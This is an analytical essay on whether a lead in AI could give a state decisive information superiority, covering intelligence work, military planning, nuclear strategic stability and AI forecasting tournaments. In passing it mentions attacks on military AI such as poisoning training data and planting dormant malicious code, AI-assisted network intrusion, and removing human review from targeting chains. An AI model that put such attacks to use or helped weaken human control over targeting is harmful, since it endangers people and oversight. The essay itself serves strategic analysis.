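# Would a lead in AI give a state decisive information superiority? Intelligence, military planning and strategic stability

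## What do information superiority, a lead in AI and strategic stability mean?

In military usage, a side has information superiority when it can collect, process and use information better than its opponent while denying the opponent the same ability. American planners made this a formal goal in the 1990s, when new sensors, digital networks and precision weapons seemed likely to let the side that saw more win with fewer losses. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the subject because AI models can now do part of the reading, sorting, comparing and drafting that makes up much of the work of intelligence agencies and military staffs. A state with much better AI than its rivals might therefore know more about them than they know about it, and might plan and decide faster. Some writers expect this advantage to be large enough to override nuclear deterrence. Others expect a modest advantage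 that rivals soon copy or counter. The two groups often use the same terms to mean different things, so this section defines them.

### From more data to better decisions

The standard definition of information superiority comes from *Joint Vision 2010*, a document by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services. GAO's *Defense Information Superiority* (1998), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, dates the document to 1996. *Joint Vision 2010* defines information superiority as "the capability to collect, process, and disseminate an uninterrupted flow of ...", together with the ability to exploit the enemy's flow or cut it off. The definition is relative, so a state can gain superiority by improving its own information or by disrupting the enemy's. The Joint Chiefs wanted to do both, through attacks on command posts, network intrusions to deceive enemy commanders, and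 encryption and physical security at home. They asked for "more than just an edge", but conceded that no technology would remove the fog of war and expected enemies to attack American information systems in return.

*Joint Vision 2010* set out a vision of future war. Doctrine, the principles by which armed forces plan and fight, followed in 1998. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* made offensive and defensive information operations part of commanders' ordinary planning.

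In the 1996 text, information was already a means to an end. Soldiers who knew more about their surroundings would make "better decisions more rapidly", and dispersed units could concentrate their fire on a target without first gathering in one place. A later Defense Department dictionary entry, reproduced on the IT Law Wiki, goes further and defines information superiority as the "operational advantage derived from" the abilities that the 1996 text lists. An army that collects everything but gains nothing from it has information superiority only under the older definition. The same wiki page includes a more demanding definition from a department directive, in which one side dominates information so thoroughly that it can operate "without effective opposition". Anyone who says that AI will bring information superiority could mean any of the three.

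Planners came to call their real aim "decision superiority". The more common term now is decision advantage, which means making better or faster decisions than an opponent because of what one knows and how one processes it. The Real Time Regional Gateway, a system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs, shows how this differs from merely having a lot of data. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and processed them inside the country. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach troops now took hours, sometimes minutes. Some of the gain came from new sources, but a good part must have come from the shorter delay, since a correct report on where a bomb-maker slept last week is of little use to a patrol tonight. Military writers call the collection of information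 about an opponent, by sensors and other means, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

The Iraq example comes from Grossman and Goldman's *From Data to Victory* (2026), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the NSA. They argue that armed forces should now pursue "analytic superiority", a term they proposed in a 2024 article. They mean the advantage a side gains by gathering and processing data, building models from it and using them in military systems, while degrading the adversary's efforts to do the same. A model here is anything that turns data into a usable output, such as a prediction, a classification or a summary. Examples include the firing tables of nineteenth-century gunners and the image-recognition software in a drone.

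Much of this was implicit in 1996. Grossman and Goldman add a detailed look at the steps between data and action. Someone must obtain good data, run the computers, build a model accurate enough for the job, fit it into a weapon or a staff's routine, and train people to use it. Projects fail at each of these steps, and an enemy can attack each one, for instance by poisoning the data a model learns from or by planting malicious code that lies dormant until a war begins. A side with excellent sensors and an intact network may therefore still lose the contest because its models have learned the wrong thing.

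### What it can mean to lead in AI

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) states that the United States "continues to lead the world in Artificial Intelligence". It credits the talent and innovation of American industry and the government's refusal to overregulate it. Such a claim can refer to models, computing power or use, and a state can be ahead in one while trailing in another.

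A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An AI lead, in the strict sense, is the gap between the most capable AI available to one state and the most capable available to its rival, measured in months or in capability. The state ahead is the leader and the state behind is the follower. Forecasts of very large leads usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

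Computing power, an input to AI models, consists of advanced chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. A state needs it to train large models and then to run many copies of them at once. More computing power usually helps, but it doesn't strictly determine how good a model is. Grossman and Goldman point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised the industry in early 2025 with models roughly competitive with American ones at what was probably a fraction of the cost. (The famous figure of about $5 million covered only the final training run.) DeepSeek had less access to the best chips and made up for it in part with new algorithms. It presumably also trained its models on the outputs of American frontier models. This practice, called distillation, lets a cheaper model copy much of a stronger model's ability.

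Chip counts and test scores don't show who has put AI into working intelligence and military systems, or to what effect. Grossman and Goldman think this use is the deciding factor. They argue that a "good enough" model in service always has more operational value than a better one still in a laboratory, and they say flatly that AGI does not confer advantage in warfare. As evidence that the best model is often unnecessary, they cite the spring of 2026, when smaller specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws as Mythos, a frontier model from the US company Anthropic. They criticise the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 for treating the contest as a race to field the most powerful model. They also describe a hypothetical war in which Blue uses frontier models to support its commanders and supply a distant front, while Red runs small models on linked, ordinary mobile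 phones to gain overwhelming analytic superiority in the first 24 hours. They leave open which side would have the advantage in the fighting.

"Always" seems too strong, because a well-installed model is no help with a task that only the better model can do, and nobody knows how many such tasks a war between major powers would contain. But the distinction is sound. A lead of some months in models does not show that a state's army is ahead, though the lead may still be valuable even if the army is slow to adopt them.

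The term "super intelligence" can mislead because it now has two meanings. President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows that the order defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including an ordinary image classifier. AI researchers and companies have long used the term differently. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* gives the industry's meaning as systems more capable than humans at every imaginable skill.

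The order does not require agencies to revise older documents, so the same programme may appear as AI in a paper from the summer of 2026 and as SI in a paper from the winter. The Navy has adopted the new term in doctrine, strategic assessments and wargame papers, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has become the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes the office's head on using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". In the official sense, this phrase covers the data platforms and software that the office already runs, but a foreign analyst who read it in the researchers' sense would conclude that the United States was announcing a superhuman weapon.

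### Stable and unstable pairs

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees a gain in striking first, even in a crisis. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes it in much the same way and adds that it does not rule out war. Two rivals in a stable relationship may still fight because one decides that its core interests require it. Stability prevents wars that neither side wants but that start because each fears the other will strike first.

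Strategic stability between two states depends mostly on what would survive an attack. A counterforce strike is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

Suppose that two states have 100 missiles each, all in fixed silos whose positions the other side knows. Every missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If an attacker aims two warheads at every silo, and the two succeed or fail independently, each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving. The attack takes 200 warheads, which is 67 missiles. Afterwards the attacker has 33 missiles left and the victim has about four. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can. The pair is unstable because in a crisis both have a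 strong reason to fire first, even if both would much prefer peace.

If each state now moves 50 of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, even the best possible first strike leaves the victim with at least 50 missiles and 150 warheads, enough to destroy the attacker's cities. This pair is stable because neither state could gain enough from striking first to justify the retaliation, and a government that receives an alarming but doubtful report can wait. The stable and unstable pairs have the same number of missiles and warheads but differ in what each side knows about where the other's weapons are, which is why a contest over information can affect nuclear deterrence. Beliefs matter as much as hardware, since Horowitz defines stability by the balance that the states perceive. A government that wrongly thinks its rival has found its submarines will behave as if it belonged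 to the unstable pair.

A pre-emptive attack is one a state launches because it believes an enemy strike is imminent. For example, a government might see preparations for a missile launch and fire before the missiles leave. In a preventive attack, the attacker faces no imminent strike but expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. If a state thought that its rival would be able to track its submarines in three years' time, it might consider a preventive attack on the rival's tracking programme today.

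The rival could try to prevent this by promising never to use the new ability, but it will have less reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. In what political scientists call a commitment problem, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. This can lead to war even between governments that fully understand each other.

### Three claims of rising strength

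People who say that AI will give a state a military advantage may be making any of these claims:

1. AI gives an edge in particular battles.
2. AI gives a lasting military edge.
3. AI gives a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals.

An edge in particular battles requires only that the model work on data that forces in the field can get, that its output reach a person or a weapon in time, and that the enemy lack a counter on that day. It may not require a frontier model, and it may be short-lived. Grossman and Goldman describe Ukrainian drones that in 2024 used image models to stay locked on a target after Russian jamming had cut the link to the pilot. By their account, Russia regained the advantage in 2025 with drones on fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. That exchange supports the claim about battles but is little evidence for or against any larger advantage.

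A lasting military edge requires the leader to renew its advantage at least as fast as the follower copies it, counters it or hides from it. The leader would also have to turn its lead in models into a lead in using them, across logistics, planning and intelligence as well as in one type of weapon. And a lack of information would have to be what limits the leader's success. If an army is short of shells or infantry, knowing more about the enemy only partly makes up for the shortage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognized this in 1996, when they warned that many missions require troops to occupy ground and that the promises of technology were less certain in those missions, especially in cities and jungles.

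A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a similar definition. Its central requirement is that the leader reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it would find unacceptable. Ordinary superiority falls well short of that. In the silo example, the attacker destroys 96% of the enemy's missiles, but the victim still has about twelve warheads to fire at cities. The leader would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon, stop those that survived, or paralyse the enemy's command before it could order a launch. It would need to be confident of success beforehand, without a full rehearsal, and would then have to hold its position against every later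 attempt to catch up.

Better intelligence is only one conceivable route to such an advantage. Patell and Guest also mention new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly refined influence operations, but they call all of these speculative and say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. They add that foreign governments might fear it enough to attack preventively to stop the United States from acquiring it, even if it is technically out of reach.

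## How could better AI give a state better intelligence and better plans?

Any advantage from AI, in one battle or over a whole rivalry, has to come from doing particular jobs better. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2024), a paper for the American research organisation MITRE, lists the stages of the intelligence cycle. An agency decides what it needs to know, collects raw information, extracts the useful data, has analysts evaluate and combine that data, and sends the result to decision-makers. The answer usually prompts new questions, which restart the cycle. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes this work as delegation, since no policymaker can sit in on a foreign government's deliberations. AI could help at almost every stage, though different things limit the gains at each one.

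### Reading what the sensors collect

Intelligence agencies now collect more than their analysts can read. Convery quotes Robert Cardillo, a former head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who estimated that it would take eight million analysts to read the next 20 years of commercial satellite images by hand. The agency that runs American spy satellites says it has put more than 200 new ones into low orbit in two years, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*. A model that reads every image adds information even if it reads each one less well than a good analyst would, because it covers images that nobody would otherwise look at.

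All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or field, already use the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered command-and-control system. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets marked. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) repeats a public report that processing imagery into a strike recommendation once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. Neither figure measures how often the marked objects are real targets.

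Accuracy improves when a system combines sources, which the military calls fusion. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. An image model catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. It will flag nine launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Now add a model that detects radio signals, with the same error rates but independent errors. If the system reports only vehicles that both models flag, it reports about eight launchers and one other vehicle. Together, two mediocre detectors produce a list that a commander can use, although it misses two launchers. In practice the errors are never fully independent, because a good decoy may fool both sensors.

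Convery warns that better collection can also overwhelm analysts. Matei and Reed cite research in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. They propose a system that takes in far more than it passes on, so that a platoon leader sees only the few alerts that concern him. This gives him less to read, but he also never sees the information that the software filters out.

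### Breaking into networks

A satellite can photograph a ministry but not the files on its computers. To steal those, a spy agency's hackers must find a flaw in the software, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to the ones that hold the valuable files, and copy them without setting off an alarm. AI models can take on each of these tasks, and a state can run many copies at once against many networks. A language model can then translate and sort the stolen material, which removes an old limit on how much of it an agency could use. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that new tools had helped analysts process information acquired in secret (The Star, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders*, 2025). The CIA's hacking centre also plans to use more AI, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

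A state could gain a large advantage in cybersecurity before its AI is much use elsewhere. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, and gives cybersecurity as its example. But a state can also use a model that finds flaws in a rival's software to find and repair flaws in its own. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports the company's view that defensive and offensive techniques overlap. The leader's advantage therefore lies mostly in the time between when it finds a flaw and when the follower repairs it. That time is long for networks that are rarely updated.

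States that trail in AI, and criminals, can use the same methods against the leader. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026) relays a press report about an attack on an unclassified system that American intelligence analysts use to study public sources. The attackers are believed to have used ARTEX, an autonomous AI tool for testing a network's defences. Officials said the attack did not affect classified systems. It is not known who the attackers were or what, if anything, they took.

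### Secrets that nobody has to steal

Pruet and colleagues think AI might also shorten the time that secrets stay secret, without any break-in. Their argument is conceptual and rests partly on interviews with former officials and scientists, so it shows what could happen but not how likely it is. They divide secrets into social and technological ones.

A social secret is a fact about the human world, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. Guards, vetting and encryption protect it, and so does the difficulty of predicting people. If a model could predict people well enough from their speeches, appointments, budgets and past choices, it could reconstruct roughly what ministers said in a closed room without anyone bugging it. The paper treats this as an extreme limit. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official for cyber policy, describes a more modest version in her interview, in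 which enemies could find American forces through patterns in how they operate. For example, an air force that always moves its tanker aircraft two days before a raid reveals the date to any enemy who notices the pattern.

A technological secret is knowledge about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick of physics that makes a weapon work. Nature is the same for everyone, so a clever enough rival can discover the secret independently. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years before outside researchers also discovered it and published it. A capable AI model might rediscover a weapon design in the same way, without spies or stolen blueprints. The work could take place inside a small data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing.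 The state whose secret was rediscovered might not find out, and would also know less about what its rival was inventing.

A state can be surer of a rediscovered algorithm than of a reconstructed cabinet meeting, because it can test the algorithm by running it. The reconstruction gives at best a probability until events confirm or refute it. Knowing there is a 70% chance that the cabinet approved an attack is useful, but much less useful than having the minutes. There may also be no decision to discover, because the leader has not yet made up his mind.

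Many secrets that matter in war fit neither category well. The location of a mobile missile launcher or a submarine at sea, for example, depends on both physical facts and human orders, and it may change overnight. Inference can narrow the search, but a sensor or a spy still has to find the launcher or submarine.

AI may expose old secrets as well as new ones. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. A rival can record encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. The American standards agency announced a competition for replacements in 2016, and organisations need many more years to install them. The slow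 development of quantum computers made this gradual replacement possible. An AI model could discover a mathematical way to break encryption with no such warning, and a state that had it could immediately read years of messages recorded from its rival.

### Forecasts, plans and traps

Planners also need to know what the other side will do. According to The Star, the CIA has built a chatbot that simulates foreign presidents and prime ministers so that analysts can question them. The article gives no figures on how often the answers match what the real leaders do. Forecasting works best where similar cases are plentiful. *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book by three economists, reports that they call such cases the "sweet spot" for AI, where the data are rich and the user can trust the prediction. A leader considering nuclear war for the first time is very far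 from this sweet spot. A model that has read all of recorded history may still forecast his decisions better than an analyst can, but there would be too few comparable cases to check whether it does.

Once a staff has a forecast, a model can draft dozens of courses of action, check each against the available fuel, roads and ammunition, simulate the enemy's reply, and discard those that fail. Much of the benefit may come from plain bookkeeping. According to Defense One, Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the war with Iran had shown the Pentagon needed to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks. The department is now working to add supply chains, budgets and the readiness of forces to Maven. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) considers a more ambitious use of AI. She expects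 the advantage to go to the side that uses it to steer its opponent's choices towards predictable paths.

Pruet and colleagues use the idea of planning depth to explain how better AI might give a state better plans. Planning depth is the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably work out consequences, given limited time, limited computing power and noisy information. Some situations contain a trap, a move that looks good at first and turns out badly only several decisions later. For example, an army, Red, moves its supplies from scattered depots to one large railhead close to the front. Its opponent, Blue, withdraws, and Red advances. Blue then destroys the single bridge on which Red's supplies depend. A Red staff that looks three decisions ahead sees a shorter supply route, a retreating enemy and captured ground, but it would have to look four decisions ahead to foresee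 the loss of the bridge.

In this example, if Blue can see four decisions ahead and Red only three, Blue can set a trap that Red can't detect. The trap stops working if Red improves to four, and Blue gains nothing more from it by improving from six to ten. Small differences in ability can therefore matter a great deal at some points and hardly at all at others. Traps may also carry little risk. One that gains ten units if the enemy falls for it and loses one unit if he doesn't is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds one in eleven. A state that used AI to design such traps could lay many of them.

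An AI lead could help a state plan further ahead by searching more options or by predicting each step more accurately. If there are ten plausible options at every decision, looking three decisions ahead means examining 1,000 sequences, and looking four ahead means 10,000. A planner that checks every sequence therefore needs ten times the computing power to look one step further. A better model can look further by ignoring hopeless options, as strong chess players do. But chess players can see the whole board, while planners in the real world can't, and their errors accumulate. A planner who predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, has a better than even chance of getting six steps right in a row, but not seven. At 95% accuracy, the limit rises to thirteen steps. So a modest improvement in predicting each step could double how far ahead it is useful to plan, while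 extra computing power applied to poor information would add little.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that analysts track how much model output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity to national purposes in an emergency. A state with a huge number of privately owned chips might be slow to use them in a crisis.

### From detection to action

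A mobile missile launcher may stop only briefly to fire, so armies try to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. Convery describes a 2020 American test, Project Convergence, for which the Army reported cutting that time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The result came from one engagement in a test environment, in which software found and located the target and a person approved the shot.

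Speeding up one link in the chain helps only until another link becomes the slow one. If processing the images takes 12 hours, getting approval takes half an hour, and the weapon needs an hour to arrive, the whole chain takes 13 and a half hours. If AI cuts the processing to one minute, the chain takes about an hour and a half, and a launcher that stays in place for two hours becomes vulnerable. A better model that cuts the processing to one second saves only another 59 seconds, which lets the attacker hit almost no additional targets. To go faster, the attacker would need quicker weapons, weapons based closer to the target, or less human review. Convery expects the pace of combat to push commanders towards removing people from parts of the chain, and doubts that they will trust the machines enough to do it willingly.

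### One reserve and two roads

Analysts can calculate how much better information improves a decision. For example, a defender has one reserve force and knows that an attack will come along one of two equally likely roads. He holds with probability 0.9 if he puts the reserve on the right road and 0.4 if he puts it on the wrong one.

With no intelligence he has to guess, and his chance of holding is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. A report that is right 80% of the time raises that to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and perfect intelligence raises it to 0.90. If his reserve were weak, it would raise his chance only to 0.5 on the right road and leave it at 0.4 on the wrong one.

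| Intelligence | Chance of holding, strong reserve | Chance of holding, weak reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The value of intelligence has a limit. For the strong reserve, perfect knowledge adds 0.25 to what guessing achieves, and no AI model can add more once the defender knows which road to block. A report that is right 80% of the time provides more than half of that gain. If the leader in AI has perfect reports and the follower has reports that are right 80% of the time, the leader's advantage in this decision is 0.10.

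Information is also worth little without forces to act on it. Perfect intelligence adds only 0.05 for the defender with the weak reserve, who still does worse than the defender with the strong reserve does by guessing. Forces can replace information. A defender with two strong reserves could block both roads, so he would gain nothing from knowing which one the enemy will take.

Someone who expects a large advantage from AI has two good replies. The first is that the ceiling applies to one decision, and wars contain thousands. A defender who must hold in ten independent battles like this one succeeds about 1% of the time by guessing, 11% with the 80% reports and 35% with perfect ones. The second is that intelligence may give the defender options that are missing from the example. If he learned early enough where the enemy was assembling, he might attack there and never have to defend either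 road. Both advantages still depend on forces that can reach the right place in time, and an enemy who loses the first few battles will adapt.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, raises a more basic objection. It treats AI as a cheaper and better way of making statistical predictions. Georgia Tech's summary of the article divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and the action itself. When prediction becomes cheaper, the other parts of a decision become more valuable. In war, good data and clear judgement are often scarce. The defender's software may predict correctly which road the enemy will use, but somebody has to decide whether defending the town behind it is worth the lives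 of the reserve troops.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude from this that armed forces that adopt AI will become more complicated, because they need people and procedures to supply the data and the judgement. They also conclude that rivals will attack both the data and the judgement. They therefore expect uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, rather than the rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power that others expect.

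The economic theory behind the objection is less conclusive than the objection suggests. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a choice between a safe action, which pays the same in all circumstances, and a risky one, whose payoff varies with the circumstances. Judgement means working out what the payoff would be in each circumstance, which takes effort. A good prediction is of little use to someone who has never considered what he would want if it came true, so better prediction usually makes judgement more important. But in complex environments, where there are many possible circumstances, this effect depends heavily on whether better prediction allows people to automate the decision.

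General-purpose models have made that possibility more serious since 2022, because they do some of the judging. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement for the first time, and that all its analytic platforms would have "AI co-workers" within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Writing such a report means deciding what matters, which source to doubt and what to leave out. According to The Decoder, the assistants will help draft assessments and verify findings, while people continue to make the important decisions. One report of unknown quality is little evidence of how good AI judgement is, but it shows that the agency is prepared to delegate some judgement to AI.

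How far this answers the objection depends on the kind of judgement involved. Some judgements apply aims that a government has already settled, as when a staff ranks targets under a commander's orders. A model can learn to make these judgements from orders, doctrine and past decisions, so cheaper AI may well replace people in that work. But people still have to choose the aims. A president could use a better model to estimate the likely losses from a blockade, but would still have to decide what losses to accept.

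The data part of the objection is harder to answer. A general model needs fewer specially prepared examples than older systems did, but it cannot determine where an enemy brigade is today without information from a sensor, a spy or an intercepted message. Even a state with the best model would depend on that information, and a rival might find it cheaper to cut off or corrupt it than to build an equally good model.

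## How well do current AI systems do intelligence and planning work?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions whose answers become known within a few months. Forecasting is the best-measured part of intelligence work because researchers can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. There is much less evidence on how AI models reason in a crisis or draft a military plan, and it suggests that they do these tasks less well.

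### How a tournament scores a forecast

Metaculus, an online platform for forecasting world events, runs regular contests between people and programs. A typical question from early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares to the public before 15 March. Entrants give a probability, and the platform scores them once the outcome is known.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every score starts from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. A forecaster who says 99% gets −0.01 if right and −4.6 if wrong. Going up to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the score if the forecaster is right, but lowers it to −6.9 if the forecaster is wrong.

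Under this rule, forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Metaculus gives an example on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect to gain 28 points by saying 80%, but to lose 34 by saying 99%.

Some questions are harder than others, so tournaments use a relative measure called the peer score. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the other forecasters on average. In most tournaments the platform also averages the score over the time a question is open, which rewards people who get close to the answer early and stay there.

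### Bots against professionals

Between January and April 2026, Metaculus had 173 automated forecasting programs, or bots, compete on 297 questions about politics, economics, technology, health and other subjects. Ten of the platform's professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same with those of the ten best bots.

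The bot team scored −1.25 points per question against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, it had scored −20.03. If the Pros gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, the bots would score about −20 for having said 57% and about −1.25 for having said 69%.

The next round was even closer, with the Pros winning by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

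| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results show a large change within about a year, after four rounds with no clear improvement. They don't prove that the teams are equal, since 99 questions are too few to tell a small difference from none. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

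On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. The article cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and that the Cup covers only about four months, while many institutions need forecasts over years.

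Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, by his own estimate, and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one man can do this with models that anyone can rent, a state that trails in AI probably can too. The leading state would need AI better than today's best to gain much of an advantage from forecasting public events.

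Metaculus also compared 65 bots that differed only in the underlying model and its settings. The best used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3 against the others. A bot using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came fifth with 7.2, and the two bots' confidence intervals overlap. None of these plain bots reached the top ten of the full spring tournament, where the leaders had added more elaborate research and ways of combining several forecasts. So part of a bot's performance comes from the system people build around the model, much as Grossman and Goldman would expect.

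### The argument over ForecastBench

The other main source of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that matched superforecasters on this test. The system did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. But combining the system's forecasts with the market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not reflect.

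In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

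ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from published data series, such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. A machine that can look up a lot of data has an advantage on these. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern events without close precedent. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

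Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the Institute's comparison because the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same months, and their results also suggest near-parity.

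*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with the current market price, which they receive along with each question. Of the 527 forecasters in the test by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than a program that just copied that price would have done. After Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, no forecaster had beaten the price by a statistically significant margin, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The correction is necessary because if 500 forecasters with no real skill beyond the price each take a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 will seem to beat it by luck. A high place in this ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do without a price to start from. Intelligence agencies usually have to do without one, because no market covers questions such as what a general told his deputy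 that morning.

Some earlier claims of superhuman forecasting deserve less trust than either of these tests because they relied on backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a survey of such analyses, warns that information about the outcome can leak into the test. One claim rested on Brier scores, where lower is better, for 177 old Metaculus questions. The model scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction that nobody had applied to the crowd. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

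### From public questions to secret ones

Some of this ability carries over to intelligence work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's bot read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. Open-source analysts do the same kind of work. The author thinks that machines can replace much of what people call judgement with sheer research, because people often rely on a hunch only when the proper analysis would take a week.

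According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, an agency could buy 2,000 AI forecasts for the price of one human forecast. It could then ask about every provincial governor and every port, and repeat the questions daily. A state that already employs excellent forecasters is therefore likely to gain more in coverage than in accuracy from AI at first. Governments have begun to buy AI forecasting services. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, published by Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

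However, the tournaments leave out much of what makes intelligence work hard. Their questions are precisely worded and have definite answers within months, the relevant facts are mostly public, and nobody plants false evidence to mislead the entrants. An intelligence analyst has to work with fragments, some of which an enemy has planted, and may never learn whether the assessment was right. A system that has learned to trust official documents could do worse on such material than a suspicious human. But an agency could also give its model secret reports that no tournament bot has seen. The public tests can't show which effect is larger.

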